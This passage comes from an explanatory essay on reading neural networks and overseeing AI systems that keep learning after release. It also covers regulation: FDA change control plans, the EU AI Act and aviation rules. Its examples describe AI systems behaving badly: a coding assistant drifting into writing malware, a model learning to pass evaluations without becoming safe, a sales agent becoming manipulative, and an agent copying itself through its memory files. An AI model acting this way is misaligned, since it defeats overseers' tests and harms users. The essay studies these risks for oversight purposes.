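The overlap score is the sum of the smaller of the two weights at each place in the table, divided by the sum of the larger ones. If a head puts 0.8 of a word's attention on the first word and 0.2 on the previous word, and the program predicts 0.6 and 0.4, the overlap is (0.6 + 0.2) / (0.8 + 0.4) = 0.67. Hayes and colleagues first reported an average overlap above 75 per cent, and the revised paper gives a median of up to 70 per cent.

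They then ran the programs inside three of the models in place of the heads' own tables, starting with the best matches. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity rose by as little as 16 per cent on average. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not fall significantly until they had replaced more than 30 to 40 per cent of the heads. The choice of program mattered, because perplexity rose more than tenfold within the first 5 to 10 per cent of heads when they used programs from the wrong category.

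But some of the best-matched heads were also among the easiest to remove without harm. In TinyLlama, one of the three models, deleting heads raised perplexity no more than replacing them with programs did, until about a quarter were gone. In the other two models, replacing heads with programs did less harm than deleting them at every level. Many heads put most of their attention on the first word of the text, and Hayes and colleagues think the first heads replaced contributed very little.

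*When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) also suggests that replacing a quarter of the heads is a fairly easy test. Replacing that share of a small model's heads halfway through training raised its final perplexity by only about 0.7 per cent. The rest of that model had the second half of training to adjust, whereas Hayes and colleagues changed models that had already finished training.

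The programs are also less specific than they look. For 95.8 per cent of the heads in GPT-2 and 99.9 per cent in TinyLlama, the best match was a program written for another head. The description of a head's best-matching program may therefore mislead in the way McDermott warned about, because the language model wrote it to explain a different head.

### What the untranslated part may hide

Hayes and colleagues' programs replace only the table that determines where a head attends. The network still computes what information to take from there and what to do with it. Accuracy fell when the researchers replaced most of the heads, which they blame mainly on the substantial share of heads with overlaps below 60 per cent.

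A high average overlap can also hide rare exceptions. Hayes and colleagues found heads in Llama-3B that mostly attend to the first word but occasionally do something else. Suppose a head attends to the first word in 999 texts out of 1,000 and to the phrase "ignore the barrier" in the other. A program that always attends to the first word would overlap with the head by at least 99.9 per cent on average. Replacing the head with this program would barely change the average perplexity, yet the one exception might be what an overseer most needs to know.

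Replacing the head with the program removes the rare behaviour from that head and lets a person read the rule that now determines where it attends. If the program only describes the head, the original keeps running and still has the rare behaviour, which the description leaves out.

McCoy and colleagues' equations have a similar gap. Their tests show that GPT-OSS can still do its tasks when vectors computed from the equations replace its original ones. If the original vectors also carried information that those tasks didn't require, the equations could lose it without affecting the answers. McCoy and colleagues say the differences between the network and a pure symbol system might be noise, but might also give the network abilities that a pure symbol system lacks.

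### Reading a network again after retraining

These results are strong evidence against the idea that distributed representations are inherently unreadable. The equations predicted combinations they had not been fitted to, and editing one part usually changed the model's behaviour as expected. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) adds that tensor products can account for several existing methods of interpreting networks. Unlike Gao and colleagues' sparse models, the language models in these studies were not specially trained to be readable.

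However, researchers have mostly found structure where they already knew what to look for. McCoy and colleagues chose the roles before fitting the equation. A successful fit doesn't show that the network uses exactly those roles, because a richer set of roles can imitate a simpler one. They also studied only tasks that a simple symbolic program could do perfectly. On most ordinary language tasks, networks do better than any known symbolic program, and nobody can list all the roles in advance.

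This limits what an overseer can learn when a developer retrains the network. The old equation describes the old weights, so someone has to fit it again. For GPT-OSS alone, McCoy and colleagues' experiments used just over 3,000 GPU-hours. The overseer could then repeat the edits and the tests on missing combinations. Comparing the two equations number by number would reveal little, because training can stretch or rotate the vectors without changing the structure. Programs from MIPS raise the same difficulty. Its two versions of the five-number sum look completely different but do the same thing, so an overseer would have to compare their outputs or prove them equivalent.

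Suppose a language model reads requests for the delivery robot, and an overseer has fitted an equation with roles for the parcel, the route and the destination. If the fit gets much worse after retraining, the overseer knows that something has changed, though not necessarily what. But if retraining made the model treat politely worded requests as less urgent, polite customers would wait longer, and the equation could still fit as well as before because it has no role for politeness.

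In an earlier version of McCoy and colleagues' method, the fitting procedure learned its own roles. That might reveal a change nobody had thought to look for, but a person would still have to work out what each new role meant.

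## Approving systems that change after release, 2019 to 2026

A developer who retrains a network knows when to test it again, but the overseer of a system that keeps learning after release may not, even if the system's representations are human-readable.

Suppose version A of the delivery robot has the small program that deletes a rule after ten successful trips that contradict it. In January an inspector watches the robot stop at the stairs and approves it. In March builders lay a ramp over the stairs, and staff override the stairs rule ten times to send parcels up the ramp, so the program deletes the rule. In April the builders remove the ramp, and the robot rolls down the stairs. Anyone who opened the rule file would have noticed the missing rule, but nobody had a reason to look because the inspector's report still described a robot that stops at stairs.

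### Three places to keep what a system learns

Pacchiardi and colleagues sort learning after release into three levels, by where the system stores what it learns. One system can learn at all three. At the first level, a system adapts within one session, as when a chatbot uses earlier messages. At the second, it writes to an external store that it can read in later sessions. At the third, its parameters change, which in a neural network usually means its weights.

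The levels differ in what an overseer can do about a change:

| Where the change is kept | What people can inspect | How they can compare it with an earlier version | How they can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current session | The transcript, if someone saved it | Put the same question to a fresh session | End the session |
| An external store | The entries, if they are text | Compare the two files line by line | Delete an entry or restore an old file |
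| The parameters | Numbers that mostly mean nothing individually | Run the same tests on both versions | Restore a saved copy, losing everything learned since |

None of these remedies reverses what the system has already done.

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe the problem for testers with a simple formula. A system's response to an input *x* is a random draw from

p(· | z, x),

where *z* is the system's state, including its memories and weights. In a frozen system, *z* never changes, so the same question always gets the same range of answers with the same probabilities. In a system that learns, *z* depends on what has happened to it. If it learns separately from each customer, a company with a million customers may be running a million different systems, and it tested only the one they all started from.

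*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, published in January 2026 by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, explains why the third level worries researchers most. Someone can delete a harmful document that a system retrieves, but nobody knows how to reliably remove the same material once the system has absorbed it into its weights.

### How an approval goes out of date

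The Oxford article describes a hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot, that refuses to write malware when evaluators test it. After release, CodeBot updates its weights according to what satisfies its users. Some users object to its refusals, saying they are security professionals, and most of them are. CodeBot therefore learns that complying usually pleases people, and it refuses less often over thousands of conversations. The evaluators' report no longer describes its behaviour, even though nobody attacked it.

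Pacchiardi and colleagues point to similar side effects in ordinary training. When developers rewarded one model for a "Nerdy" personality, it began to mention goblins more often. Such side effects could develop gradually after release. A medical system that learns from sympathetic conversations might become worse at reasoning about patients' privacy. An attacker could also steer the learning, for example through a series of chemistry lessons that each look harmless.

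Constant testing is only a partial solution, because the system can learn from the tests. The Oxford article warns that a model could learn to pass evaluations instead of learning to be safe.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that continual learning would cost developers their "last-mover advantage". Developers can now choose the training data, add safety training and test the model before release, and use does not then change the weights. With continual learning, a model's last training comes from its job. An agent rewarded for sales might become more manipulative, as a salesperson might. The post also suggests that testers could not easily imitate months of accumulated memories, in which each entry depends on earlier events.

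The post mainly distinguishes updates that are bounded and legible from those that are unbounded and inscrutable. A bounded system can drift only so far from the version people tested, and people can read legible updates. The post therefore favours learning through text, but mentions one way text is riskier. An agent whose acquired personality is stored in a few files could copy itself by copying those files, without stealing any weights.

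### Testing where a system might go

Since nobody can test every customer's copy after every update, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose evaluating *trajectories*, or how a system's abilities and tendencies change over time. They aim to map which kinds of behaviour a system can develop and how likely each is, and to forecast how a particular copy will change.

To make the map, evaluators would run many copies of the system through long sequences of simulated use in a sandbox. Some sequences would follow a script, some would come from simulated users who react to the system, and in others the system would choose what to do next. At regular intervals, the evaluators would switch off learning and run ordinary tests. They would use the results to train a monitor to predict how a system's behaviour will change, given its current state and upcoming inputs.

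For the delivery robot, this might mean weekly tests at the stairs in a few hundred simulated buildings. These would show that the rule had been deleted if at least one building had a temporary ramp.

Pacchiardi and colleagues admit two obstacles that better-engineered tests may not overcome. First, the system may be *chaotic*, so that tiny differences grow very quickly. Suppose two copies differ by 0.001 and the gap doubles every session. After ten sessions it has passed 1. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely would extend reliable forecasts by only about ten sessions. Second, there may be several *attractors*, or patterns of behaviour that a system settles into and rarely leaves. Even if every simulated history leads to a harmless pattern, a rare history could still lead to a harmful one. Testers can prove that either problem exists by finding one example, but they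 cannot rule it out with any number of uneventful runs.

Their remedy is to build systems that are easier to forecast. A developer can make the update rule *contractive*, so that differences between copies shrink. A developer can also limit how much experience a system accumulates, or install a circuit breaker that pauses learning when the monitor can no longer track the system.

They answer several objections:

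- **Perhaps no general-purpose learner can avoid both obstacles.** They accept that this is possible and say that only experiments can settle it.
- **Filters on a system's output may be enough.** They reply that filters catch clearly harmful outputs but may miss a new ability or tendency, or catch it too late.
- **Developers already retrain and attack their models before release to see what could go wrong.** Those tests, they say, leave out what a particular copy goes through later.
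- **Researchers who study learning systems already test after each step.** That works when the system has one well-defined task, but not when it has countless tasks and learns separately from each user.

The case for testing trajectories is convincing, but such testing is still mostly a proposal. The one existing monitor cited in support of it predicts how a language model's behaviour shifts within a session, and changes at that level are the easiest to inspect and undo. Regulators have had to act without such tools.

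### The FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, including software, before companies can sell them. In a 2019 discussion paper, it observed that the AI devices it had approved typically used "locked", or frozen, algorithms. A manufacturer that wanted to improve one might have to apply again. The FDA proposed that manufacturers could instead describe future changes in the first application, in a *predetermined change control plan*.

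In February 2020 the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps users capture ultrasound images of the heart, together with a plan for changing it after release. Congress wrote such plans into law in December 2022. The FDA published draft guidance on them in 2023 and final versions in December 2024 and August 2025. The draft covered machine learning, and the final versions cover AI more broadly.

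As the FDA (2024) describes it, a plan has three parts:

1. The *description of modifications* lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
2. The *modification protocol* sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and install them, so that the device stays safe and effective for all the groups of patients it is meant for.
3. The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

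According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the agency reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make each change in the plan without a new application, provided it stays within the device's intended use. FDA Law Blog's *Small Change* (2025) notes that the agency recommends including only a "limited number" of changes.

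Suppose a company sells software that flags bleeding in brain scans. Its plan allows it to retrain the software every six months on scans from newer machines, provided that the new version finds at least 92 per cent of the bleeds in a fixed set of 500. The company retrains and gets these results:

| Type of scanner | Bleeds in the test set | Found by the old version | Found by the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
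| Newer | 450 | 415 (92%) | 432 (96%) |
| Older | 50 | 45 (90%) | 38 (76%) |
| All | 500 | 460 (92%) | 470 (94%) |

The new version passes, and hospitals with older scanners get worse software. A plan that required at least 88 per cent on each type of scanner would have blocked the update. The safeguard therefore doesn't require anyone to read the network, but it does depend on someone guessing in advance which groups an update might harm. Detecting tumours as well would be a new use, so the company would need a new application for it.

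Healthcare Dive reports that the FDA has authorised plans through all three of its main review routes. These authorisations show that manufacturers can write plans the agency will accept, but they don't show how well the updated devices performed.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and systems that screen job applicants. It covers both symbolic systems and systems that learn. The European Commission (2025) explains that the Act's definition of AI includes logic- and knowledge-based systems that draw inferences from encoded knowledge, which would include a modern version of MYCIN.

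A law firm's marked-up text, Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the provisions as they stood after the amendments of July 2026. Several bear on readability and learning:

- **Interpretable output (Article 13).** The organisation using a system must be able to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions must also list any changes that the provider has planned in advance.
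- **Human oversight (Article 14).** The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, override its output and bring it to a halt in a safe state. They must also be able to stay alert to the temptation to rely on it too much.
- **Records (Article 12).** The system must be able to log events automatically, including those that help people to spot a substantial modification.
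- **Feedback loops (Article 15).** Providers of systems that keep learning must reduce the risk that biased outputs shape later inputs. A hiring system that learned from the people it had itself recommended could otherwise keep confirming its own preferences.

None of these articles requires a readable representation. A network nobody can read could comply if its users can interpret its outputs and stop it. Omitting a readability requirement is sensible given how often people misjudge rules they can read, but it leaves open how well a user must understand the system to notice a problem.

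Under the main rule on change, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a *substantial modification*. This is a change that the provider did not foresee in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a system's continued learning does not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined the changes in advance, had them assessed and documented them. CERRE is a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, and both companies supported the series that includes this paper or gave it input.

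This is close to the FDA's approach, and it gives providers a similar choice. The more changes the first assessment covers, the fewer will need a new assessment later. CERRE calls the scope of that first assessment a strategic decision. It gives examples where it is unclear whether a change needs a new assessment. A retailer might retrain its applicant-screening system every year on the latest applications, which could shift its accuracy for different groups. Or the vendor might replace the system's underlying general-purpose model with a newer one. In June 2026 CERRE was still asking for official guidance on cases like these.

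Another of CERRE's invented examples shows a gap that better guidance on single systems would not close. A hospital uses one system to score each patient's risk from an operation, and a second to monitor patients afterwards and raise the alarm sooner for those with high scores. The provider of the first system retrains it on data from more patients, as its plan allows, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. But the second system's alarm thresholds were set for the old scores. If an elderly patient's score falls from high to low, the unchanged alarm system now sounds later. Both systems' approvals remain valid, even though no one has approved the combination.

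### Dates and a reason to leave designs alone

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

High-risk systems already on sale by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling units of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption gives providers a reason to leave an old design alone even if a change would make it safer. It is less clear whether learning in use would count as a design change.

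The same amendments include a list of codes for the independent bodies that assess some high-risk systems. The codes show which technologies a body is competent to assess, with one code for symbolic and expert systems and another for systems that learn from their environment. They don't set different safety standards, although under an existing rule, the Act's data quality requirements apply only to testing data for systems built without training.

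### Aircraft and machines

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been more cautious about learning in operation. Its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers models that developers train beforehand and freeze for approval, and excludes models that learn in flight. A manufacturer that wanted to certify an excluded model would have no agreed method to follow, though the exclusion is not quite a ban. Manufacturers can still improve a frozen model by training a new version and seeking approval for the change.

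The AI Act applies to aircraft mostly indirectly. When the Commission writes aviation rules about AI used as a safety component, it must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account, and the 2026 amendments extended this duty to more parts of aviation law. The amendments also moved machinery to indirect coverage. The Commission must add corresponding AI requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. Those requirements would probably cover a delivery robot's learned stair detector.

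### Four ways to handle change

Regulators and researchers have, in effect, four options, which they can combine:

| Option | What it costs in adaptation |
|---|---|
| Freeze the system and release new versions | It learns nothing between versions |
| Permit changes within set limits | It can change only in ways that someone foresaw |
| Retest when something triggers it | It may have to stop learning during the test |
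| Let it learn only in a readable store | It cannot gain skills that require new weights |

Current safety testing relies on freezing systems because this gives the clearest link between a test and the system in use. But a frozen system can become unsafe when the world around it changes. Blüml and colleagues tested frozen Atari agents, and most did much worse when the games became easier. A frozen system will also repeat a mistake until the next version, however often users correct it.

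Regulators have the most experience with permitted change. It suits a device with one task and a clear measure of success, like the brain-scan software, but is much less suitable for a general-purpose assistant because nobody can list in advance what it will learn from millions of users.

Retesting on a trigger can catch unexpected changes, but only if they set off the trigger. The Oxford article suggests a *drift bound*, which would require a new evaluation when a model moves too far from the tested version. Whether the bound catches dangerous changes depends heavily on how distance is measured. Suppose version B of the delivery robot must be retested when the distance between its tested and current weights exceeds 1. The first update, which sent the robot down the stairs, changed two weights by 0.5 each, a distance of √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71, so it would not trigger a test. By the third update,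 the robot handled both red doors and stairs correctly, but it had moved √(1² + 0.5² + 0.5²) = 1.22, so it would trigger one.

A trigger based on behaviour would work better with a test at the stairs. Monitors that compare predictions with events can also fail, as when HYDRA's barely registered the storm that blew its birds off course. The Oxford article expresses hope that researchers will learn to check directly whether the parts of a network that produce refusals have survived an update, but acknowledges that current methods for reading networks assume the network does not change.

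A readable store is the easiest kind to correct, and systems can clearly adapt through notes on some tasks, such as the Reflexion agent's household chores. There is much less evidence that overseers would notice a bad note among thousands, and the experiments on people reading rules are not encouraging.

It is also unclear how much a system can learn through notes alone. The LessWrong post quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who argues that a model could not invent whole new fields, as people have done over thousands of years, through text in its input alone. The post suggests that bounded, legible updates may be enough for most jobs, but that the hardest research might need unbounded changes to the weights. In that case, it suggests, companies might keep the learning system in-house and release frozen copies as often as they could test them. The public would then use a tested system, while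 the company's own staff worked with one that was still changing.
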